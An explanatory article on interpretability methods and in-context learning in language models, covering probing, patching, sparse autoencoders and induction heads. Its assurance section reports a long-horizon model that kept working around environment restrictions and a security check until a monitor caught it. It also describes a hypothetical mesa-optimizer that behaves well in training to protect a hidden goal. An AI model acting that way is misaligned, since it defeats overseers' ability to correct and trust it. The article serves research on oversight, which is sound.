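# Interpretability and the opacity of learned adaptation in large models

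## What learned adaptation is and how researchers look inside it

Learned adaptation is a change in a trained neural network's behaviour caused by its input alone, while the network's internal numbers stay as they were after training. The network adapts by a procedure that nobody wrote and that emerged from training. The most familiar cases come from large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. If a user pastes in a few worked examples, the model usually answers in the same pattern. A record of rewards or a long conversation can also shift its answers.

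Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what large models have learned and how they produce their outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that it is needed because people design the training procedure, and so decide how a model learns, but do not specify what it learns. In learned adaptation, part of what the model has learned is a way of learning.

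### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network uses the same ones for every prompt. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Any adaptation within a conversation must therefore show up in the activations, because nothing else inside the network changes.

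Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream: a running vector at each token, to which every layer of the network adds its output. Attention heads do part of the adding. A head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, so that the vector at the end of a sentence can hold something about its subject. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do the rest, and they transform the vector at each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic is simple:

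final vector = initial vector + Σ (attention output + MLP output), with the sum running over all layers.

To choose the next token, the model compares the final vector at the last position with a stored direction for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher that token's score, or logit. Since the final vector is a sum, researchers can split a logit into contributions from individual heads. This is a large part of why transformers are suited to study from the inside.

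### The outer loop and the inner loop

The outer loop is training, which sets the weights. The inner loop is the adaptation that the trained network carries out on one input, with the weights fixed. Researchers call this adaptation in-context learning when text in the prompt drives it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context learning as the ability to learn a new task, or get better at a known one, from information in the prompt without any explicit update to the model's parameters.

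Meta-learning produces an inner loop on purpose. Suppose engineers train a network on thousands of small games, each with its own hidden rules. No fixed strategy scores well on all of them, so training favours weights that let the network work out the rules of each game as it plays. The trained network then improves within a few rounds of a new game, although its weights no longer change. Language models acquire their inner loop less deliberately. Their training text comes with no list of tasks, yet in-context learning still emerges from it. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues listed the reasons for this among the field's open problems. In some cases, the inner loop might be an optimization process with its own objective, a possibility called mesa-optimization.

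Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, belongs to the outer loop. It changes the weights, so its effects carry over to every later prompt, whereas the model loses what it picks up in context once that context is gone.

### One prompt with two sets of labels

A prompt might contain several short film reviews, each followed by the word "Sentiment:" and a label. "A joy from start to finish" is labeled "positive", "I left after an hour" is labeled "negative", and a few more pairs follow. The prompt ends with a new review, "I would happily see it again", followed by "Sentiment:", and the model predicts "positive" as the next token.

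There are at least two ways to get there. In task recognition, the reviews and the two label words are enough for the model to pick out a task already known from training, here the sorting of opinions into good and bad, and it applies what it already has. In task learning, it works out from the examples which kind of review goes with which label. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, put the difference as an equation. If a model only recognizes the task, then

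p(label | new review, pairs) = p(label | new review, reviews, labels).

The prediction would be the same if the prompt listed the reviews and the labels separately, without showing which label belongs to which review. Both kinds of model answer "positive" on the ordinary prompt, so the correct answer doesn't show which kind a model is.

Suppose we swap the labels in the examples, so that "A joy from start to finish" is labeled "negative" and "I left after an hour" is labeled "positive". A model that only recognizes the task still answers "positive" to the new review, while a model that learns the mapping answers "negative".

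In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether models would follow examples with swapped labels. They used sentiment and five other two-way classification tasks, with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the usual labels, so a model that followed the swap would score below the 50% expected from random guessing. Small models' accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the example labels were wrong; if it had reversed every answer, its accuracy would have been 9.7%. Even the largest version of GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, so the examples disrupted its usual labelling without getting it to adopt the swapped labels. Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on instructions, also never fell clearly below 50%, while plain PaLM fell to 31%. Wei and colleagues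 concluded that models gain the ability to override prior knowledge as they get larger.

Later results make model size look less decisive. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) covers models that replace some or all attention with a compressed running memory. All of them learned flipped labels on the paper's language-understanding tasks, including two with little more than a billion parameters. But the ability can be incomplete. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with the default ones. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) includes a task where the model must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. In-context learning alone struggled severely on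 this task and fine-tuning did much better, so the outer loop can teach a mapping that the inner loop fails to pick up. It seems best to assume that recognition and learning both contribute to an answer, in proportions that vary with the model and the task.

Pan and colleagues separated the contributions differently, using 16 classification datasets. They first gave models examples with random labels. A model can't learn anything from these pairings, so any remaining accuracy must come from recognition. That accuracy was above chance even in models of 350 million parameters, and it stayed roughly flat as model size or the number of examples increased. They also replaced the familiar label words with arbitrary labels, such as numbers, freshly assigned for every prompt, so that the model had to rely on the pairs. Accuracy with these labels rose with both model size and the number of examples.

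They caution that a large model that handles new labels might be mapping the pattern in the examples onto a concept from training, which would be a more advanced form of recognition. In the film reviews, "sentiment, but reversed" could likewise be a task from its training. Researchers cannot tell from outputs alone whether the model learned something new or recognized something familiar, so they examine its activations.

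### What a probe can read

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For the film reviews, they would run many ordinary and swapped prompts through the model, record the residual stream at the last token after some middle layer, and train the probe to tell from each vector whether its prompt was ordinary or swapped. A linear probe does this by measuring how far each vector extends along a single direction w. If the probe sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contain information about the swap.

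A model may not use the information that a probe detects in its activations. Imagine a small model that answers "positive" whether the labels in its prompt are normal or swapped. Its attention heads still mix each review with the label that follows, so its activations could well differ between the two kinds of prompt. A probe could detect that difference with high accuracy even if the difference doesn't affect the model's answers. The same probe might do equally well on a large model that does follow the swap, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the information influences the answer.

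Barez and colleagues point out that a probe can also mislead by detecting something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form the probe cannot detect.

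What a probe supplies is correlational evidence: a property and a pattern of activations occur together. Causal evidence takes an intervention, in which researchers change something inside the network, let the rest of the computation run on, and see whether the output changes. The probe's own direction offers a short route from one to the other. In what researchers call amnesic probing, they strip from the activation h whatever lies along w,

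h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and let the model finish. Should the large model now go back to answering "positive" on the swapped prompt, that is evidence that its answer depended on what the probe had read, provided that the edit did not damage other information on the way. If the answer stays the same, the question remains open, because a second copy of the information may survive elsewhere.

### Ablation, patching and steering

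Researchers ablate a whole component by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs, to test whether a behaviour depends on that component. If removing an attention head changed the answer from "negative" back to "positive" on the swapped prompt but had no effect on the ordinary one, that head would be a good candidate for a part of task learning.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that carry out these two functions in Llama 3 8B and five other models. They objected that ablation measures how much a head matters but doesn't show how it works, so they started from geometry. The stored directions for "positive" and "negative" span a plane within the much larger space of activations. A head gets a high recognition score if a large part of its output lies in that plane, whichever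 label it favours, and a high learning score if its output within the plane points away from the wrong label and towards the right one. They report that ablating the high-scoring heads affected recognition and learning separately, and that the recognition heads pull the model's state towards the plane while the learning heads rotate it within the plane. However, the scores only count what a head writes directly towards the output, so a head that works by feeding later heads could rank low. A component may also contribute to a behaviour even if ablating it has no effect, since redundant pathways can preserve the behaviour.

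Patching is a more delicate operation. Researchers run the ordinary prompt and save its activations, then run the swapped prompt and replace one component's output with the saved version. They measure the effect as

effect = M(original run) − M(patched run),

where M is often the gap between the logits of the two labels. The two prompts contain the same reviews and differ only in the labels, so if the patch turns "negative" into "positive", the component carried something about the labels that the answer depends on. The result holds for that pair of prompts, though, and another pair could point to another component. It also locates the information without explaining the computation that produced it.

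Researchers mainly use ablation and patching together to find circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that they claim carries out a given behaviour. They test whether it is necessary by removing it and checking whether the behaviour suffers, and whether it is sufficient by leaving it intact, patching everything outside it with activations from a different input, and checking whether the behaviour survives. Small circuits that pass both tests are rare. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

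Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to subtract the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on swapped ones. If adding v on an ordinary prompt produces "negative", that direction can cause the swapped behaviour. This does not by itself show that the model relies on the direction when it reads a swapped prompt without steering, because adding v can affect several things at once or produce the same answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A vector that works for film reviews may also do nothing for another task.

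### Sparse autoencoders

All these tools require researchers to decide beforehand what to look for, whether a property, a component or a contrast between prompts. Reading the network neuron by neuron would avoid this, but it is difficult because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for images of both cats and cars. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

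A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and z lists how strongly each dictionary direction is active. One term rewards accurate reconstruction and the other keeps most of the entries in z at zero. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and researchers usually label it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. On the film reviews, an SAE answers the question which features are active at each token, and it might turn up one for mismatched labels that nobody had thought to search for.

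A plausible label does not establish that the model uses the feature, so researchers again test this by ablating the feature or steering along it. There is also some doubt whether the features are the network's own units. SAE training builds in assumptions about how activations behave, and the resulting dictionary depends partly on chance. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers train the same SAE on the same data from different random starting points.

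## Why hidden adaptation is a reason to study a model's internals

Developers want evidence that a language model will behave acceptably in conversations that have not happened yet. Anwar and colleagues use the word assurance for any way of providing such evidence. Behavioural tests count, and so do explanations of the model's internal processing. Learned adaptation is a reason to want the explanations as well as the tests, and the argument goes like this:

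1. A deployed model's behaviour depends on its inner loop as well as on what training stored in its weights.
2. Tests sample few of the contexts that the model will meet.
3. Different inner procedures can agree in the tested contexts and disagree in others.
4. So assurance requires knowledge of the procedure.

Objections only slightly weaken the premises about contexts and procedures. The conclusion is too strong, but a weaker version is still defensible.

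### Context can change what a model does

In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from instructional material in its prompt. A test without that material would have missed the ability. Harmful abilities could appear in the same way. Anwar and colleagues warn that such in-context learning might give a deployed model dangerous new capabilities or let it bypass safeguards, and people already use it for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training. They also discuss a 2024 proof by Petrov and colleagues that a fairly small transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function given the right prompt. No safety training could protect such a model against every prompt. However, the proof relies on hand-picked weights and unrealistically long prompts, so it may well not apply to trained models.

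Anwar and colleagues call in-context learning a black box and describe two competing theories of it. In one, which is close to task recognition, the prompt only selects from pattern-matching heuristics that the model acquired in training. In the other, the model runs a learned optimization algorithm on the material in the prompt. If prompts only select heuristics, the inner loop may not add much, because developers could test the heuristics one by one and wouldn't have to worry about how they are selected. But in 2024 the pattern-matching theories covered only learning from worked examples. They did not explain how models learn from feedback during a conversation, learn several tasks in sequence or pick up tasks unlike those in training. Testing each heuristic would also be difficult because nobody has a full list of them, and a long prompt may draw on several at once.

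Anwar and colleagues listed eight open questions about in-context learning, and researchers have since made progress on some of them. One was which properties of large text datasets make in-context learning emerge. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues give a mathematical answer for contexts that resemble the training data in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025). Anwar and colleagues also asked what interpretability could contribute to a general understanding of in-context learning. The separate recognition and learning heads that Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 are a step toward an answer. Neither result settles whether large language models run an optimization algorithm in context, or which one. In 2024, researchers still disagreed about the algorithm even for transformers trained on linear regression.

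### What tests leave out

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test prompts and finds no failures. If those prompts are a random sample of what users will send, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows for up to about 300 failures in a million prompts. The calculation no longer applies if users send different kinds of prompts.

The number of possible contexts is enormous. Just reordering 16 worked examples gives about 21 trillion prompts. Most of the orderings presumably make no difference, but it can be hard to guess what will. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 was much less accurate at counting when the correct answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100. Few human testers would have thought to check for that. Newer models may not have this problem, but they could have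 others that are just as hard to guess.

The natural response is to test more widely and more cleverly. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, recommend treating opaque models like participants in a psychology experiment. The swapped film-review labels are an experiment of this kind, and they reveal something about the procedure without anyone opening the model. Testers can also make their claims more precise. Anwar and colleagues suggest statements of the form

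f|_A ≈ g,

which means that model f behaves approximately like the function g on every input in the domain A. If the model's behaviour changes smoothly across A, tests at a sample of points also support claims about the points between them. This is a good objection, and for many ordinary uses wider testing is probably enough. But the smoothness itself needs evidence, and a model's behaviour can shift quite suddenly as the number of examples in its prompt grows. A designed experiment also only separates the hypotheses that somebody has thought of.

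Long-running agents make the sampling problem worse. An agent is a model that takes actions, receives the results and continues, so after some hours its context consists largely of its own earlier work. To test how it behaves on the third day, a tester may have to run it for three days, and another run could produce a different context.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction in their computing environment, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction. The company discovered these failures during limited internal use, after its existing evaluations had missed them, and paused access. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which looks like a case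 of learned adaptation. The persistence may instead be a general tendency that training put in the weights and that long runs only give more opportunity to appear. OpenAI published no measurements of the model's internals that would distinguish learned adaptation from such a tendency.

The same account supports the case for better testing. OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures and reports that improving the model's performance on them made the deployed model safer. Training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer runs. The company also added a monitor that reviews each whole run and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were of low severity. None of this required an explanation of the model's internals.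 The evidence comes from the developer and includes no failure rates, but it suggests that outside measures can reduce misbehaviour substantially. They worked here because people noticed the failures early and could pause the model. OpenAI similarly concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour and that testing needs to be combined with monitored deployment. Learning from failures is much less attractive where a first failure would be hard to notice or undo.

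### Procedures that agree in training and part later

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to find the door in a maze. It is rewarded in training for reaching a door, and all the training doors happen to be red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things therefore get identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first goes to a door and the second to a red object. Testers can't distinguish the two by running more mazes with red doors. Procedures that learn from a prompt can differ in the same way. For example, two regression methods can make the same prediction from one set of examples and different predictions from another.

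The paper is mainly about mesa-optimization, in which a trained model is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for ways to keep water in the bottle, but the designer who searched for a good shape was one. By this definition, whether a trained network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so observing its behaviour isn't enough to tell. If it is one, its objective may differ from the one the outer loop used to train it.

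Why would training produce an optimizer? The paper offers a toy model. Let P be the total amount of optimization that training can do, and N the number of situations that each need a completely different policy. Giving the model the ability to do an amount x of optimization for itself costs training f(x). Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all N situations, while the model can apply all of its own optimization, x, to the one in front of it. Adding a unit of x therefore improves performance overall as long as it takes less than N units of training effort. The more varied the training, the more it favours a model that does its own optimizing. Language models train on very varied text, so they would seem likely to meet this condition. But Hubinger and colleagues stress that this analysis rests on questionable simplifications,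 and point out that gradual training may be unable to reach an optimizer even where one would perform well.

A capable optimizer with the wrong objective could also pass tests on purpose. In another example from the paper, an agent's objective is to reach corner B of a room, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. Only the first two of five episodes are training. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, the training process changes its objective to A, so it reaches B just once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it does better by its original objective. An agent that plans this way will have the same perfect training record as an agent whose objective is to reach A.

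It is uncertain how much of this applies to real systems. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and wrote that systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. By 2024, according to Anwar and colleagues, controlled experiments had given evidence that transformers can approximate gradient-based learning on simple statistical problems. This is learned optimization, but reducing prediction error on numbers in a prompt is very different from planning across episodes to protect a goal. Mesa-optimizers are also hard to look for because there is no general, precise definition of an optimizer. The premise does not depend on them, though, since the agent in the maze would still go to the wrong place if it were only a collection of simple habits.

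A better objection is that theory may predict the adaptation without anyone identifying the procedure. Riechers and colleagues start from the training loss, which is a sum over positions in the text. To minimize it, a model must predict the next token at each position as well as the preceding context allows. If the statistics of the data are the same at every position, the average uncertainty about the next token cannot grow as the context gets longer. A well-trained model of any architecture will use whatever useful information the earlier tokens carry. In-context learning is therefore a consequence of good prediction, and for data with a known source, the theory predicts exactly how that learning proceeds.

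Researchers trained transformers on sequences of coin flips, where each sequence came from one coin in a bag of differently biased coins. Suppose the bag has equal numbers of coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, and the model gets a fair one. Before the first flip, the ideal prediction is 50% heads, with an expected loss of 1 bit. If the first flip is heads, the coin is more likely to be biased towards heads, so the ideal prediction rises to 7/12, or about 58%. This prediction is worse for the fair coin, so the expected loss rises to 1.02 bits before falling again with more flips. The trained transformers followed the predicted loss curves, including the initial rise. So the way a model adapts to one kind of sequence depends on all the other kinds it saw in training, and researchers could calculate that dependence without looking at the model's activations.

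This narrows the range of possible disagreement, because well-trained models have to make similar predictions on most of what resembles their training data, but some disagreement remains possible. Riechers and colleagues limit their claims to contexts from the training distribution and leave other contexts to future work. Even within the distribution, the loss is an average. If one kind of context accounts for one token in a million, a model's loss could be 5 bits higher on each of those tokens and its average loss would rise by only 0.000005 bits. An increase that small would have little effect on training, although a user in that context might notice the worse predictions.

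Another of their experiments shows how little can be learned from the loss about the procedure a model uses. Each training text was about either a Mr. Dursley or a Mr. Wonka, so a model could predict the name after "Mr." once it had appeared. The loss dropped suddenly during training in transformers, and did the same in a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and has no attention heads. The theory explains why both kinds of network acquire this ability, but is of little use for predicting how either will treat a text unlike the ones it trained on.

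### Whether assurance needs the procedure

An example from Binz and colleagues illustrates what it's like to know a procedure. A biologist has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. The average length of a species varies around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. After t insects with lengths x₁ to xₜ, Bayes' rule gives the best prediction as

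(4 · 10 + 9 · Σx) / (4 + 9t),

which comes to 13.8 cm here. Anyone can see from the formula that the order of the measurements doesn't matter and that each insect counts 2.25 times as much as the starting assumption of 10 cm. It also exposes a weakness. If somebody enters a fourth insect as 500 cm by mistake, the prediction jumps to 123 cm. Nobody has to run the procedure on bad data to find this out.

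Binz and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on many such problems, and its predictions closely matched those of the formula. But because the network consists of weights, one has to try it on a 500 cm insect to learn what it predicts, and the close match on ordinary insects doesn't guarantee a match there. In their view, perhaps the biggest drawback of meta-learning is that it never provides an analytical solution that people can inspect and reason about. They add that it is generally impossible to verify that a meta-learned procedure is optimal, and that in some reported cases it was not. They are discussing models of human cognition, where researchers at least choose the training tasks, whereas nobody can list the tasks a language model is trained on.

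Reading what a model writes while it works could be a much easier way to get information about it. In one case OpenAI describes, the model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was working around a security check, so a person or a monitoring program could learn its intention by reading. Where models reason at length before they act, it would be foolish not to use this, though how much monitors can rely on it in current models is an empirical question.

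Reading a model's written explanations is a limited substitute for interpretability. In the film-review prompt, the answer is a single token, so the model has adapted to the examples before it writes anything. Naseem (2026) notes in the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that written explanations can also be superficial or misleading. A reader who has only the text cannot independently tell a faithful explanation from one that is only plausible.

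Assurance does not always require knowledge of the procedure. Anwar and colleagues compare language models with bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose safety would be very hard to assure without the underlying physics. But doctors prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Those trials are informative because future patients are much like the patients in the trial. An ordinary chatbot with a narrow job may be close enough to this case for tests and monitoring to suffice. For a model that works for days in changing surroundings, developers also need some reason to expect that it will behave in new contexts as it did in the old ones. Knowing the procedure would be the most direct reason, though assurance may be possible without it.

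### What a useful explanation would deliver

The insect formula sets a high standard because it covers every possible input. Explanations of large models will usually be partial, but they can be useful in the same way if they predict what the model does in untried contexts. Researchers should write down the prediction before running the test. Suppose they claim that a model answers "negative" to a good review because certain heads copy the label of the most similar review in the prompt. They could then predict its answer when only the comedies have swapped labels, and how the answer changes when they ablate those heads. An explanation that only redescribes the prompts it came from adds nothing to the tests.

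An explanation of a model's internals also needs a stated domain, like the A in f|_A ≈ g, and an estimate of how much behaviour it leaves unexplained. Finding a circuit that accounts for 80% of the variance may be good science, but the rare failure that matters for safety could easily be in the other 20%. For mesa-optimization, Hubinger and colleagues want methods that determine whether a system is performing some kind of optimization, what it is optimizing for and what information it takes into account. Finding a component that represents a goal would not be enough, because a model can represent the goals of people described in the text it processes without pursuing those goals.

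Partial explanations can still make testing more efficient. If researchers knew that a model gives extra weight to the latest example, testers could concentrate on prompts where that example is wrong. This would help considerably even if most of the procedure remained unknown, as long as the finding still held for the version of the model that people use.

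## Induction heads and the continuation of repeated patterns

If a text contains A followed by B, and A then occurs again, B is often a good prediction for the next token. An induction head is an attention head that makes this prediction. Researchers at Anthropic described the circuit behind it in 2021 and traced it to the weights in small transformers. Few examples of learned adaptation have been explained as completely, so this circuit is a good case for asking how much of in-context learning one explained circuit can account for.

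### The two-head circuit

Given the text "Zora Quill opened the door. Zora", a good model should predict "Quill" next, even if the name never occurred in training. This example assumes that each word and the full stop is a single token.

To see how, we need a little more detail about attention. At each token, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i gives to token j is

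exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ),

with the sum running over all tokens up to i. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at i. Queries and keys therefore determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies from there. The induction circuit uses two heads:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it. At "Quill" it writes a mark that amounts to "preceded by Zora". At "opened" it writes "preceded by Quill", and so on.
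2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Zora" computes its query from the current token and its keys from those marks. The best match is the mark at "Quill", so most of the attention goes there.
3. The value at "Quill" carries the identity of that token, and the head's output raises the logit of "Quill".

If the match scores 5 and the other six tokens score 0, "Quill" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 6), or about 96%, of the attention. The circuit doesn't depend on which words A and B are, so it also works on random tokens. Once "Quill" is in the text, the same steps favour "opened", so the model can repeat a whole passage.

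Work outside Anthropic also supports this account. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention of such heads with idealized versions in two-layer models. Exact attention to the previous token reversed 99% of the increase in loss from ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule reversed about 65%, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect on loss unexplained.

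The circuit can also take more than one form. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version in which the earlier head finds the previous "Zora" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

### Why one layer is not enough

The text "Zora Quill met Max Reed. Zora" should continue with "Quill", while "Zora Reed met Max Quill. Zora" should continue with "Reed". In a one-layer model, the key at "Quill" can depend on the word and its position, but not on the word before it, because no head has yet moved that information. A second head in the same layer doesn't help, because both heads read the residual stream before either has written to it.

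A one-layer model could get round this by packing the whole text into its final vector and decoding the answer from there, but it would have to be large. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that

h · m · p ≥ c · n,

where h is the number of heads, m the size of the vectors, p the number of bits of precision, n the length of the input and c a constant. With two layers, one head per layer and vectors of fixed size are enough, and p only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

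In their proof, Alice and Bob share a one-layer model. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants one of them but can't tell her which. They write a sequence in which Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob fills the places in between with zeros, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that does induction will output Bob's bit. In one layer, each head's output is a ratio of two sums in which every term depends on a single token. Alice can therefore add up her own terms and send Bob the totals, which takes a number of bits proportional to h · m · p, and he can work out the rest. But because she doesn't know which bit he wants, her message must be at least k bits long to work every time, and k is about half of n. This method doesn't work with two layers, because after the first layer the vector at each of Alice's bits also depends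 on the token Bob put before it, so she can't compute her totals alone.

The theorem sets a minimum size for a one-layer model that performs the task, but it does not show that the task is impossible for one layer. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that none of several such results shows that a given number of heads must fail regardless of their dimension and precision.

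### The 2022 case for a general mechanism

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. Their proposal covered both literal copying and a looser form of the circuit. In the looser form, if A* resembles A and B* resembles B, a head could use an earlier A* B* to predict B after A.

To measure in-context learning without choosing particular tasks, they defined a score:

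score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50,

averaged over many texts. It is negative if later tokens are easier to predict, so it is simpler to talk about the size of the improvement. In models with more than one layer, the improvement jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms.) An improvement of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, at position 500 as at position 50.

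They analysed 34 transformers and gave six lines of evidence:

1. Induction heads formed in the same window as the jump. One-layer models developed neither.
2. A small change to the architecture moved both. The researchers let each key mix in the key of the previous token, which gives a single layer what it otherwise lacks. One-layer models then showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier.
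3. Ablating induction heads in small models reduced the improvement. In those without MLPs, almost all of it came from these heads.
4. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied random sequences also did more abstract things. One matched words across English, French and German. Another attended to earlier lines with the same pattern of word types, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on the correct places.
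5. The weights of small models show how the circuit works, and a rule that reuses earlier continuations should do better as the text gets longer.
6. The measurements looked much the same in small and large models, so the mechanism might be the same too.

Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, and as medium and causal for small models with MLPs. For large models, they rate it as medium and correlational, because they did not run the compute-intensive ablations there. These ratings were fair, but people who cite the paper for the claim that induction heads explain in-context learning often omit them. The researchers also reported no evidence of mesa-optimizers, and in the smallest models a copying rule seemed to be enough to explain in-context learning.

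The explanation that worried them most was that the jump could be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then appear alongside other mechanisms that need the same skill, and in a large model those mechanisms could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

Another reason for caution is that the score after the jump was about the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues found that larger models are better at learning arbitrary labels from examples, so the score is unlikely to measure that ability. The score also rose when the researchers ablated most of the other heads. They suggest that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens that the context can help predict.

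### Training without a reward for copying

Literal induction wouldn't be enough to classify the new review in the film-review prompt. The last token is the colon after "Sentiment", and every label in the examples also follows such a colon. If three of the five examples are labeled "positive" and two "negative", the head splits its attention between those labels about 60 to 40, regardless of the new review's sentiment. This favors the right kind of answer, a label, and specifically the more common one.

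Other heads must also be involved in learning from examples. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt found across 12 models that function-vector heads mattered more for this than induction heads. A model could still need to form induction heads during training before it can develop the others, and ablating heads in a finished model cannot rule this out.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this by changing the training in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025, accepted at EMNLP 2026). Their method, Hapax, ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the context. In "Zora Quill opened the door. Zora Quill", the model still reads the second "Quill" but isn't trained to predict it. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

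They turned to this method after more direct ones failed. When they penalized the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy using a pattern shifted by one place. When they reset the weights of induction heads while training a smaller model, it formed about three times as many of these heads as usual. Training continued to produce copying as long as copying reduced the loss, so removing the circuit that researchers know about may not remove the behaviour.

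Hapax greatly reduced copying but did not eliminate it. After 5,000 training steps, the normal model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time and the Hapax model 13.3%. A third model, with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were left out. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was still 66% below the normal model's. Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads scored above 80% on the test for an induction head's attention pattern, compared with one in the Hapax model.

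The main test used 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the input. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, it should answer "Cairo". Each prompt had five examples. In some tasks with few labels the correct answer also appears among the examples, so Şahin and colleagues ran a second version that excluded it. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

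| Tasks | Normal | Hapax | Normal, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

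The Hapax model did about as well as the normal one on ordinary prompts and better when the answer was missing from the examples. With the answer missing, 28 tasks showed a significant difference, and Hapax was ahead in 26 of them. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, with Hapax scoring 25.2% on ordinary prompts and the normal model 23.0%.

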